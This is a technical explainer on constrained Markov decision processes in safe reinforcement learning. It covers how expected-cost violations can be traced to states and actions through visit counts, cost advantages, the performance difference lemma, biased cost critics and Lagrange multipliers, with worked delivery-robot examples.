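# Tracing constraint violations in constrained Markov decision processes to states and actions

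## What a constrained MDP specifies and what counts as a violation

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It is the usual way to set up a problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) specifies a reward for the program to maximize and one or more costs whose expected totals must stay within set limits. Because the costs belong to particular states and actions, a designer can at least ask which states and actions contributed to the excess when a program exceeds a limit.

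### The parts of the model

A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed. In each state, the agent (the decision-maker) takes an action a. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Each step also has a reward r(s,a), a number that is higher when the step serves the task better.

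A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following it from a starting state to the end of the task produces a run (many papers write "episode" or "trajectory"). Two runs of one policy can differ, since the policy and the transitions may both involve chance, and so the measure of a policy is an average over its runs:

J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here E stands for that average, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. With γ = 1, every step has equal weight.

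The CMDP adds a cost function c(s,a), the amount charged at once for taking action a in state s, and a budget d. The expected cost of a policy has the same form as its expected reward:

J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The problem is then to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. If there are several costs, each has its own function and budget, and a policy is feasible when it stays within every budget. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The constrained problem optimises one objective and limits the rest.

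### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

Instead of using a second function, a designer could subtract a penalty from the reward and have the agent maximise r − w·c for some fixed weight w. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more than 100 points by doing so.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei give the fullest argument in reinforcement learning for separating reward from cost. They also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate signals for the two. They argue that a designer knows the safety requirement but has no formula for turning it into the right weight w and checking that weight before training. If w is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent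 may learn nothing. A fixed weight also does not keep the agent safe during training, even if the finished policy avoids every hazard. They add that safety requirements have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A budget marks that point, but a weighted sum has no standard way to represent it. A cost function for striking a human also stays relevant whatever the robot is building.

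Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to find penalty weights that work. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times it, and trained a new agent for every combination. With the marker requirement alone, all seven weights satisfied it, and many of the agents also navigated well. With two requirements, two of the 49 agents did the task well and stayed within both limits. With three, none of the 343 did. A finer or better-designed search might have found one that did, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge makes choosing weights easier.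 But the number of combinations multiplies with each added requirement, and each combination requires a full training run.

Explicit budgets also help with accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) observe in *Position*, whereas raising a budget from 0.3 to 0.5 is a visible change that someone can contest. They also show that in some problems no fixed weight gives the right answer. For example, suppose the task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some level under 1. With any weight below 1, the solution to the penalised problem exceeds the limit, and with any weight above 1, sin x falls to zero. Their claim covers only non-negotiable requirements, and they accept penalties for soft preferences.

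Some people doubt that two functions are necessary. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) considers CMDPs as a challenge to this hypothesis and concludes that one cannot in general rewrite a CMDP as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. Another objection is that a designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn costs from human judgements, as some already do with rewards. They also conjecture, but do not test, that a list of "don'ts" is easier to learn and reuse than a single blended score.

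Keeping the cost separate from the reward also makes it seem possible to attribute violations to states and actions. J_C is an average of sums, and each term in those sums is the cost of a particular state and action. If the designer had folded the cost into the reward, a poor total could mean a collision or just a slow delivery, and she couldn't tell which from the total alone. With a separate cost, she can see which states and actions incurred it.

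### A delivery robot and three senses of "violation"

In a simple example, a delivery robot makes one decision. At Start, it takes either a short route through a corridor or a long route by road. The corridor gives a higher reward because the parcel arrives sooner, but it also has a cost, for example because people walk there.

| State | Action | What follows | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
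| Start | short | Corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Start | long | Road | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | the only one | end of run | 10 | 1 |
| Road | the only one | end of run | 6 | 0 |

There is no discounting, and the budget d is 0.3. A policy is defined by the probability p of going short. Its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is p. Reward rises with p, so the best feasible policy sets p = 0.3 and has an expected reward of 7.2. Always going long is feasible but has a reward of only 6, while always going short has a reward of 10 but an expected cost of 1, more than three times the budget. The best policy has to randomise because neither fixed choice has an expected cost of exactly 0.3. This is a drawback, because *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that choosing actions at random raises questions of accountability and explainability.

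"Violation" has at least three meanings in the literature, and they give different answers about whether a policy violates the constraint. It can mean a single step at which the cost c(s,a) is above zero. Safety Gym's default costs work at this level, with a cost of 1 if the agent has just done something unsafe and 0 if not. It can also mean a run whose total cost exceeds the budget d, or a policy whose expected cost J_C exceeds d. Only the last of these breaks the constraint as the CMDP defines it. Ray and colleagues use this last sense to score trained policies, measuring how far J_C lies above d and giving zero to any policy at or under it.

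By the third meaning, the robot's policy satisfies the constraint, since its expected cost is exactly 0.3. Yet 30% of its runs pass through the corridor, and each of those costs 1, well above the budget. A policy with p = 0.4 violates the constraint, although 60% of its runs cost nothing. Every run costs 0 or 1, so none can cost 0.3. The budget is the share of deliveries that may use the corridor. Roy and colleagues recommend writing costs as zeros and ones for a similar reason. After rescaling, the budget becomes the fraction of time the agent may spend on the behavior in question, which a designer can choose directly.

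With a larger budget, a run can contain many costly steps and still be under budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use simulated tasks with runs of up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, so a run with twenty costly steps of cost 1 each is within budget. They also describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, even though one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

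Trained policies can show a similar gap between average and bad runs. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the worst ten runs in each hundred had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of that range is weak evidence for the gap, because most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. On the easiest task, for example, three of the algorithms had mean costs of 47 to 52. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) gives clearer evidence. Its mean cost on that task was 19, which was within the budget, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Its reward was also only 2.9, compared with about 25 for those three algorithms. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents that must keep each user's request within a budget. Such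 agents can satisfy an expected-cost constraint even when individual requests frequently exceed the budget.

### Constraints on averages, on runs and on states

Designers who care about individual runs can write a different constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms, and newer papers have added more. The table compares five kinds to show how much the choice matters. Its last column gives the highest probability of going short that each would allow the robot, with the limit always at 0.3.

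| Kind of constraint | Condition | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | the average total cost of a run is at most 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance | the probability that a run costs more than 0.3 is at most δ | δ |
| Anytime | the running total never exceeds 0.3, in any run | 0 |
| Every state | no single step costs more than 0.3, in any run | 0 |
| Every continuation | from any point a run can reach, the expected cost still to come is at most 0.3 | 0 |

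The kind of constraint also determines whether a violation can be divided among states and actions. As *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) explains, an expected total adds up across the stages of a run and is linear in how often the policy visits each state and action, so each of them has a definite share. The probability of exceeding a limit has neither property. Suppose the limit on a run is 1.5 and a run incurs two costs of 1. Neither step breaks the limit without the other, and there is no obvious way to divide responsibility between them. A designer can sometimes constrain an expected total instead. For example, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so keeping the expected number low keeps the probability low. *Towards Probabilistically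 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that, with a suitable cost function, an expected-cost constraint can imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent. The shares obtained after this substitution are therefore shares of the expected total, not of the probability.

An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every moment of every run. McMahan and Zhu (2024) were the first to study such constraints formally, in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They give the example of a car, which stops when it runs out of fuel even if it would have had enough on average. A policy that is optimal under an expected-cost constraint can violate an anytime constraint by any margin. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) show the difference with a small problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. Going left earns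 one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, while going right ends the run. If no run may exceed five units of damage, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If damage only has to average five units across runs, the best policy that depends only on the current state is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. Under that policy, one run in six does no damage and about a third do more than five units.

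A run that breaks an anytime constraint does so at a definite step, the one that takes the running total over the limit. Blaming that step can be misleading, because it may be no worse than the ones before it. The sixth move left is the same action in the same place as the first, but less of the budget remains. For this reason, both papers have the policy keep track of the running total or the remaining budget. A map of the original states can't show either quantity.

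When a constraint applies to every state, a violation can occur well after the mistake that caused it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulate emergency braking with a controller that plans five steps ahead. Five steps is too few, and by the fourth step the car is braking as hard as it can but can no longer avoid a later violation. Someone who inspected only the moment of violation would see the car braking fully and miss the mistake, which happened at the last point from which the car could still have stopped in time.

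The most recent of the five kinds limits the expected future cost after every history that a run can reach. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proposed it because an ordinary budget lets low-cost runs offset high-cost ones, and a low-cost beginning offset a high-cost end. In their simplest example, two starting states lead to the same third state, where one action brings both reward and cost. The limit is 0 from one starting state and 1 from the other. The best policy takes the costly action only in runs that began under the looser limit, so whether that action in that state violates the constraint depends on where the run began. Under a constraint like this, a table of states and actions could locate violations only if it also recorded how each run began.

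### Where the cost arises, and why the policy acts as it does

In the robot example, all of the cost arises in Corridor, where the robot has no choice. It makes its only decision at Start, where the cost is zero whichever way it goes.

The cost column does not explain why the best policy goes short three times in ten. If the budget rises to 0.5, the best policy goes short half the time, though every entry in the table stays the same. If instead the reward for Road rises from 6 to 11, the best policy never enters the corridor, even though the corridor's cost has not changed. The behaviour also depends on the rewards, the budget and the available alternatives. When a neural network has learned the policy from experience, it depends on what the network responds to when it picks an action as well. A designer who asks about a violation may want to know where the cost arises or why the policy acts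 as it does, and a correct answer to one question can leave the other unanswered.

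## Splitting expected cost by visits and tracing it back to decisions

The simplest way to locate a policy's cost is to multiply the average number of times per run that the policy takes each action in each state by the cost of taking it there. These products add up to the expected cost J_C. In the robot example, this method assigns the whole cost to Corridor. To trace that cost back to the decision at Start, a designer also needs the cost still to come after each action.

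### Counting visits

Write P(s_t = s, a_t = a) for the probability that a policy π is in state s at step t and takes action a. The expected cost of step t is this probability times c(s,a), summed over all states and actions. Adding up the steps gives

J_C(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a) c(s,a)

Since c(s,a) is the same at every step, the sum over steps can go on the inside:

J_C(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) c(s,a), where ρ(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

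Without discounting, the occupancy measure ρ(s,a) is the expected number of times per run that the policy takes action a in state s. With discounting, later visits count for less. Some papers, including *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, multiply it by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1, which scales every share by the same factor.

The robot's best policy takes the short route with probability 0.3, so ρ is 0.3 for Corridor and 0.7 for Road. Corridor's share of the expected cost is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and every other share is zero.

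The shares add up exactly to the expected cost, because the derivation only changes the order of addition. A designer can add up the shares for any group of states, such as all those in one room. She has to group states when they are continuous, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so only regions have useful visit counts.

The estimate of ρ(s, a) from N logged runs of the policy is the sum of γ^t over every step t at which action a was taken in state s, divided by N. Multiplying each estimate by the corresponding cost gives estimated shares, which sum exactly to the average discounted cost of the logged runs. That average may differ from J_C. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finding the expected cost exactly would take infinitely many runs, so its experiments average a finite number of separate evaluation runs. With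 100 logged deliveries, the estimate of Corridor's share is typically off by about 0.05, and reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes about 2,100 deliveries.

The shares of rare, high-cost states are harder to estimate. A state that the policy reaches in one run in a thousand, at a cost of 100, adds 0.1 to the expected cost, which is a third of the robot's budget. But a log of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no visit to that state, in which case its estimated share is zero.

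Visit counts also discard the order of events. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that for any policy, even one that depends on the whole history, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same occupancy measure. In the small damage problem from the previous section, for example, the policy that counts its moves and the one that chooses at random both average five moves left and one move right per run. Their cost splits are therefore identical, even though only the random policy ever does more than five units of damage.

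The visits themselves have a source. If μ(s) is the probability that a run begins in s, and ρ(s) is the total of ρ(s,a) over all actions, then

ρ(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′)

In words, a run either begins in a state or arrives there from another state. No delivery begins in Corridor, so all of its 0.3 visits come from deliveries that go short at Start. The next section uses the same equations in a linear program.

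### The cost still to come

The cost-to-go Q_C(s,a) is the expected cost from the moment the agent takes action a in state s, if it follows π from then on. V_C(s) is the expected cost from state s onwards, before the agent has chosen an action. The cost advantage A_C is the difference between them:

Q_C(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V_C(s′)

V_C(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q_C(s,a)

A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) − V_C(s)

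As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, a positive cost advantage means the action is more costly than expected in that state, and a negative one means it is safer. The values for the robot's best policy are as follows.

| State | Action | Visits ρ | Share ρ·c | Q_C | V_C | A_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Start | long | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
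| Corridor | the only one | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Road | the only one | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going short leads to a cost of 1 and going long leads to none. The policy's average cost over the two is 0.3, so the advantage is 0.7 for going short and −0.3 for going long. The shares show where the robot incurs the cost, and the advantages show where it could have avoided it. In Corridor the advantage is zero because the robot has no lower-cost alternative there.

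The braking car in the previous section shows the same separation. If the violation carries a cost, splitting the expected cost by visits assigns that cost to the final moments. By then, all the car's available actions have about the same cost-to-go, so their advantages are close to zero. The large advantages occur in the last state from which the car could have stopped in time.

An action with a positive cost advantage is not necessarily a mistake. Going short also brings 2.8 more reward than the policy's average, and even the best feasible policy sometimes goes short. The +0.7 measures how much going short adds to expected cost, but does not explain why the policy does it.

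A cost advantage of zero also doesn't mean that an action is harmless. If a robot always goes short and so exceeds its budget, its average cost at Start is the cost of going short, which gives that action an advantage of zero. The problem shows up only in the advantage of going long, which is −1, and the robot never takes that action. A designer therefore has to examine the alternatives as well as the policy's own actions, but a log of the policy's runs contains no examples of actions it never takes.

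In every state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's own probabilities. At Start, for example, 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The advantages therefore can't divide up a policy's expected cost as the visit shares do, but they can divide up the difference in cost between two policies.

### Why a new policy costs more than an old one

Suppose a designer replaces policy π with policy π′ and the expected cost rises. The performance difference lemma splits the change among states and actions:

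J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ^π′(s,a) A_C^π(s,a)

The visits come from the new policy and the advantages from the old one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) bases the CPO algorithm on this identity and cites a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford for it.

The proof evaluates runs of the new policy using the old policy's cost-to-go, V_C^π. At each step, the cost plus γ V_C^π of the next state minus V_C^π of the current state equals, on average, the old policy's advantage for the action the new policy took. When these terms are discounted and summed over a run, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the run's total discounted cost minus V_C^π of its starting state. Both policies have the same distribution of starting states, so the average of this difference is J_C(π′) − J_C(π).

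If the robot's probability of going short rises from 0.3 to 0.4, its expected cost rises by 0.1. The lemma attributes the whole increase to Start, where 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.1, and none to Corridor, where the advantage is zero. Comparing visit shares attributes the increase to Corridor instead, because Corridor's share rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Both attributions are exact, but the lemma traces the extra cost to the decision that changed, while visit shares show where the robot incurs it.

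A designer who has both policies can log runs of the new one and use the formula directly. CPO would have to run every candidate to do this while searching for its next policy, so it uses the old policy's visits to states instead. This is accurate to first order for small changes, and Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far over budget the resulting policy can go. The limit grows with the size of the change and with γ/(1 − γ)², which is 39,800 at the discount factor of 0.995 used in their experiments. They acknowledge that an update rule strict enough to carry their full guarantee would take steps too small to be practical. Old logs can therefore help explain small changes in a policy, but explaining a large change requires runs of the new one.

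### How the baseline changes the answer

The lemma compares the new policy with the old one, and the choice of baseline can change which decisions the cost is attributed to. Suppose a different robot picks up a light or heavy load and then drives slowly or fast. Driving fast with a heavy load has a cost of 1, and the other combinations have no cost. A careful policy always picks up the light load and drives slowly, and a careless one always picks up the heavy load and drives fast.

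With the careful policy as the baseline, picking up the heavy load has a cost advantage of zero, because the policy would then drive slowly and incur no cost. Driving fast with the heavy load has an advantage of +1, so all the blame goes to the choice of speed.

The careful policy's improvement can also be measured with the careless policy as the baseline. Picking up the light load then has an advantage of −1, because even driving fast would incur no cost afterward. Driving slowly with the light load has an advantage of zero, because it doesn't reduce the cost any further, so all the credit goes to the choice of load.

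| Baseline | New policy | Due to load | Due to speed | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careless | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| careless | careful | −1 | 0 | −1 |

This is because the formula evaluates each action as if the baseline policy took over immediately afterwards. For example, a heavy load is harmful only if the driver who takes over is careless.

Deciding which policy is "old" does not settle the matter. Achiam and colleagues point out a mirror image of the formula that uses the new policy's advantages and the old policy's visits:

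J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = −Σ_{s,a} ρ^π(s,a) A_C^π′(s,a)

For the change from careful to careless, the original formula attributes the increase of 1 to speed, while the mirror formula attributes it to load. Achiam and colleagues see no practical use for the mirror version because an algorithm would have to compute the cost-to-go of every candidate policy. That objection matters little to someone comparing two finished policies.

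The two formulas apply the same changes in different orders. The original changes the load first, which adds no cost while the speed is still slow, and then the speed, which adds the cost. The mirror changes the speed first and then the load. Averaging over both orders would assign half of the cost to each choice, which is the idea behind the Shapley value, discussed in a later section.

Looking only at the careless policy does not resolve this either. Choosing the light load has an advantage of −1, and so does driving slowly with the heavy load, because either change alone would avoid the whole cost. The two advantages sum to −2, although the whole cost is only 1.

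The example also shows how CPO's substitution can fail when the policy changes a lot. The careful policy never carries a heavy load, so its logs contain no state in which driving fast incurs a cost, and the estimated change in cost is 0 when the true change is 1. If the new policy instead makes each careless choice independently with probability 0.1, the estimate is still 0, but the true increase is only 0.01. This is why CPO keeps each new policy close to the last.

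If last month's policy stayed within budget and this month's does not, last month's is the natural baseline, and the original formula describes what the update did. If there is only one policy, the designer has to choose a baseline, such as the policy with the lowest possible cost, and her results mean little unless she reports which one she chose.

### Why learned cost critics come out too low

The cost-to-go values so far have all come from models small enough to solve by hand. When the state is a camera image or a long list of sensor readings, Q_C is too large to tabulate, so it is usually estimated by a neural network called a cost critic. For each recorded step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the cost of that step plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action, so the critic learns partly from its own earlier estimates.

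Critics trained in this way tend to underestimate cost, because the agent is trying to minimise it. Suppose two actions both have a true cost-to-go of 1, and the estimate for each is off by +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. But the lower of the two is 0.5 in three cases out of four and 1.5 in the fourth, which averages 0.75. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages about 0.5. Choosing the action that looks cheapest favours actions whose errors happen to be downward. In general, for errors ε_a that average zero,

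E[ min_a (Q_C(s,a) + ε_a) ] ≤ min_a Q_C(s,a)

The error then spreads, because an underestimate of cost becomes part of the training target for earlier states. Overestimates spread less, since the policy tends to avoid actions with high estimated cost.

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied this argument to cost critics in off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies. Such data match the current policy less well, so the errors are larger to begin with. They tested SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy algorithm, on two tasks. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's estimates. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within its limit.

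*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in methods that use fresh data from the current policy. It examined CPO and PID Lagrangian, which penalises cost with a weight that a feedback controller adjusts. Compared with reference values averaged over 1,000 episodes, both methods' critics gave estimates that were consistently and significantly too low across several tasks during training. The paper shows the errors only as curves, without numerical summaries, so the evidence is stronger on the direction of the bias than on its typical size.

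The theoretical argument is also weaker for methods like CPO, which shift the policy only gradually towards actions with lower estimated cost, than for methods that explicitly pick the action with the lowest estimate. For gradual shifts, the proof assumes that the critic's cost estimates are already no higher than the true values, on average, for the policy that the true costs would have produced. Because the proof depends on this assumption, the comparison with real runs matters more.

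Wu and colleagues explain why such errors do more harm to a cost critic than to a reward critic. A reward critic can be wrong about every value and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. But training compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget. If the true cost is just above the budget and the estimate is just below it, the algorithm puts less pressure on cost when it should put more.

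Attribution is somewhat less sensitive to critic errors, because an error shared by every action in a state cancels out of the cost advantage. However, minimisation leads the policy towards actions whose costs the critic underestimates, and the advantages of those actions come out too low. Suppose a critic estimates the cost of going short as 0.6 instead of 1, and is right about going long. Its estimate of V_C at Start is then 0.18, and the advantage of going short is 0.42 instead of 0.7. The choice would look less serious to a designer than it is, and the policy would appear to be well within its budget of 0.3.

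Logged runs can expose this error. The critic's average estimate at the start of a run should match the average discounted cost of the policy's runs, which here is 0.3, not 0.18. But this check can't show whether the critic is right about actions that the policy never takes.

### Whether corrections make critics accurate or only cautious

A common correction is to train several critics and use a high estimate instead of the average one. Wu and colleagues train critics that differ only in their starting weights and take the mean plus a multiple k of the standard deviation. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest estimate and describes this as a heuristic for making underestimation less likely. On its own, this correction makes the estimate more cautious but not more accurate. In the example with errors of 0.5 either way, the higher of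 two estimates averages 1.25, which is as far above the true value as the lower one's average is below it.

That can be a good tradeoff for keeping a robot safe, but it distorts estimates of where costs arise. The added amount depends on how much the critics' estimates differ, which is usually most where data are scarce. Unfamiliar states will therefore look costly, as dangerous ones do.

Wu and colleagues try to reduce the excess caution over time. Their full method, CAL, also changes the training objective so that the policy oscillates less around the budget. The policy then gathers more data in the region where it settles, the critics' estimates converge there, and the high estimate moves down towards the true value. They observed this gap narrowing on two tasks. However, on one navigation task where costs are rare, even the high estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.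 Removing the caution by setting k to zero raised violations significantly, and on two tasks the policy then never settled within its limit. Setting k too high reduced the reward.

The same bias appears when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of logged data. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counter it by adding a term to the critic's training that pushes its cost estimates upwards, then taking a high estimate from a group of critics. Their policies stayed within the cost limit on all four simulated running tasks in their main comparison, with costs between 0% and 89% of the limit. They accept that the method rules out some safe policies. The results are evidence of safer behaviour, but they don't show that the critic is accurate, because an overly pessimistic critic can also lead to low costs.

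Gao and colleagues aim for accuracy more directly. Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a new state, MICE compares it with the ten most similar states in memory and adds an extra cost to the critic's training target. The closer the match, the larger the extra cost. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic underestimates the costs of sampled runs and falls when it overestimates them. The weight also shrinks as training goes on, so the critic should eventually estimate only the real cost. Gao and colleagues prove that the critic converges to the right values if the problem is finite, the estimates are stored in a table, and every state and action is visited infinitely often. The proof does not cover critics that are neural networks.

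Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, training for ten million steps with six random seeds. The critic's error, measured against averages over 1,000 episodes, approached zero. MICE's policies violated their limits much less than the standard methods' policies did, and earned similar or higher rewards. On two of the navigation tasks, they also tried taking the higher of two critics' estimates. This reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it, and they attribute what remained to the two networks making similar errors.

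In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered performance, and 5 led to more violations than 3, even though a larger constant makes the critic more pessimistic. Pessimism alone therefore does not explain the results, and it matters which states receive the extra cost. Still, an average error near zero does not guarantee accurate estimates everywhere, since estimates that are too high near remembered hazards can offset estimates that are too low elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say that the extra cost may cause overestimation in dangerous regions. They regard this as useful for discouraging exploration there, but it is a flaw for someone using the critic to trace where costs come from.

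Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, describe MICE as making the critic overestimate risk, but did not test it. They measured other critics against recorded runs on navigation tasks with a budget of 10. Every earlier off-policy method in their comparison was either over-conservative or unstable, including CAL, even though they had lowered its update rate to keep it from becoming too conservative. The error of their own method, COX-Q, went to zero.

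COX-Q's critics predict a distribution of possible future costs, and the method pools the predictions of several critics. On the navigation tasks, COX-Q updates the policy using a cautious upper estimate computed from the worst part of the distribution. A designer can still read the average cost from the same critics, which makes the method well suited to attribution. But COX-Q underestimated cost early in training, when the agent had encountered few costs, and it exceeded its limits during that period. Li and colleagues conclude that where costs are rare, this bias is a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explores.

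A designer who wants to explain a finished policy can estimate its costs in a simulator instead of relying on the critic from training. Once the policy stops changing, the repeated search for low estimates that caused the bias is over. She can place the agent in a chosen state, force an action, let the policy continue and average the cost over many runs, much as Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did to get their reference values. The average has no systematic error, and the method works even for actions that the policy never takes. But it is slow, because at 1,000 runs per action, comparing five actions in each of 50 states takes 250,000 runs. On a real robot, forcing a suspect action could cause the harm that the budget is meant to limit, so the designer has to go back to a learned critic for the untried actions, which she can't check against the logs.

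## What Lagrange multipliers say about where a constraint binds

Visit counts can be used to find the best policy as well as to split the cost of an existing one. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the visits ρ(s,a), so a designer can solve for the visits directly. The solution gives each budget a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is about how much the best expected reward would rise if that budget were loosened by one unit. Each λ applies to the whole problem, so it doesn't identify any particular state, but it can be combined with other quantities that do.

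### The linear program and its dual

The visits of the best policy solve this problem:

maximise Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) for every state s

Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d

ρ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The equations for the states are those from the previous section, which require every visit to have a source. The objective and constraints are linear in ρ, so a standard linear programming solver can solve the problem when the states and actions are few enough to list. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a)/ρ(s). For the robot, this gives the same best policy as before, with a reward of 7.2.

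Every linear program has a dual, which is a companion problem with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the variables are a value V(s) for each state's equation and the multiplier λ for the budget:

minimise Σ_s μ(s) V(s) + λd

subject to

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every s and a

λ ≥ 0

Suppose an agent had no cost budget but lost λ in reward for each unit of cost. The inequalities make V(s) at least as large as the highest penalized reward this agent could get from s onwards. The term λd adds back the penalty for d units of cost. A policy within budget incurs a penalty of at most λd, so its reward can't exceed the dual's total for any choice of λ. The dual's optimal value is the lowest of these upper bounds, and it equals the best reward if the original problem has a solution.

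The robot's ceiling is max(10 − λ, 6) + 0.3λ. It falls until λ reaches 4 and then rises, so its lowest value is 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2.

### λ as a price

The robot's best reward is 6 + 4d for any budget d between 0 and 1. An extra 0.1 of budget adds 0.4 to the reward, and λ is this rate, 4. Above a budget of 1, the robot always goes short and more budget doesn't increase its reward, so λ is 0. In general, λ can be positive only if the best policy spends the whole budget.

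The multiplier λ depends on the units of cost. If the designer counted seconds in the corridor instead of minutes, λ would be 60 times smaller, so she can't tell which of two budgets matters more by comparing their multipliers unless the costs are in comparable units.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper limit on λ that a designer can often estimate. If some policy stays under the budget by ξ, λ is at most the reward that policy gives up relative to the best one, divided by ξ. Always going long leaves 0.3 of the robot's budget unused and gives up 1.2 in reward, so the limit is 1.2/0.3 = 4, which is also the true value. With a budget of 0, no policy has any slack, and every λ of 4 or more solves the dual. A very large multiplier may therefore simply mean that the budget leaves no slack.

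### What the price explains about an action

Given the multiplier λ, a designer can compare actions by their Lagrangian value, Q_R(s,a) − λQ_C(s,a), where Q_R and Q_C are the expected reward and cost from an action onwards. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Lagrangian value in their state. If one action is strictly better than the rest, the policy always takes it because the others bring too little reward for their cost when cost is weighted by λ.

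At Start, going short is worth 10 − 4 × 1 = 6 and going long is worth 6 − 4 × 0 = 6. The equal values explain why the best policy can use both routes, but not why it goes short three times in ten. For any probability p of going short, the penalised objective is

J_R − λ(J_C − d) = 6 + 4p − 4(p − 0.3) = 7.2

Every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including "always short", whose cost of 1 exceeds the budget of 0.3. That budget applies to the whole problem and cannot be inferred from the Lagrangian values at Start.

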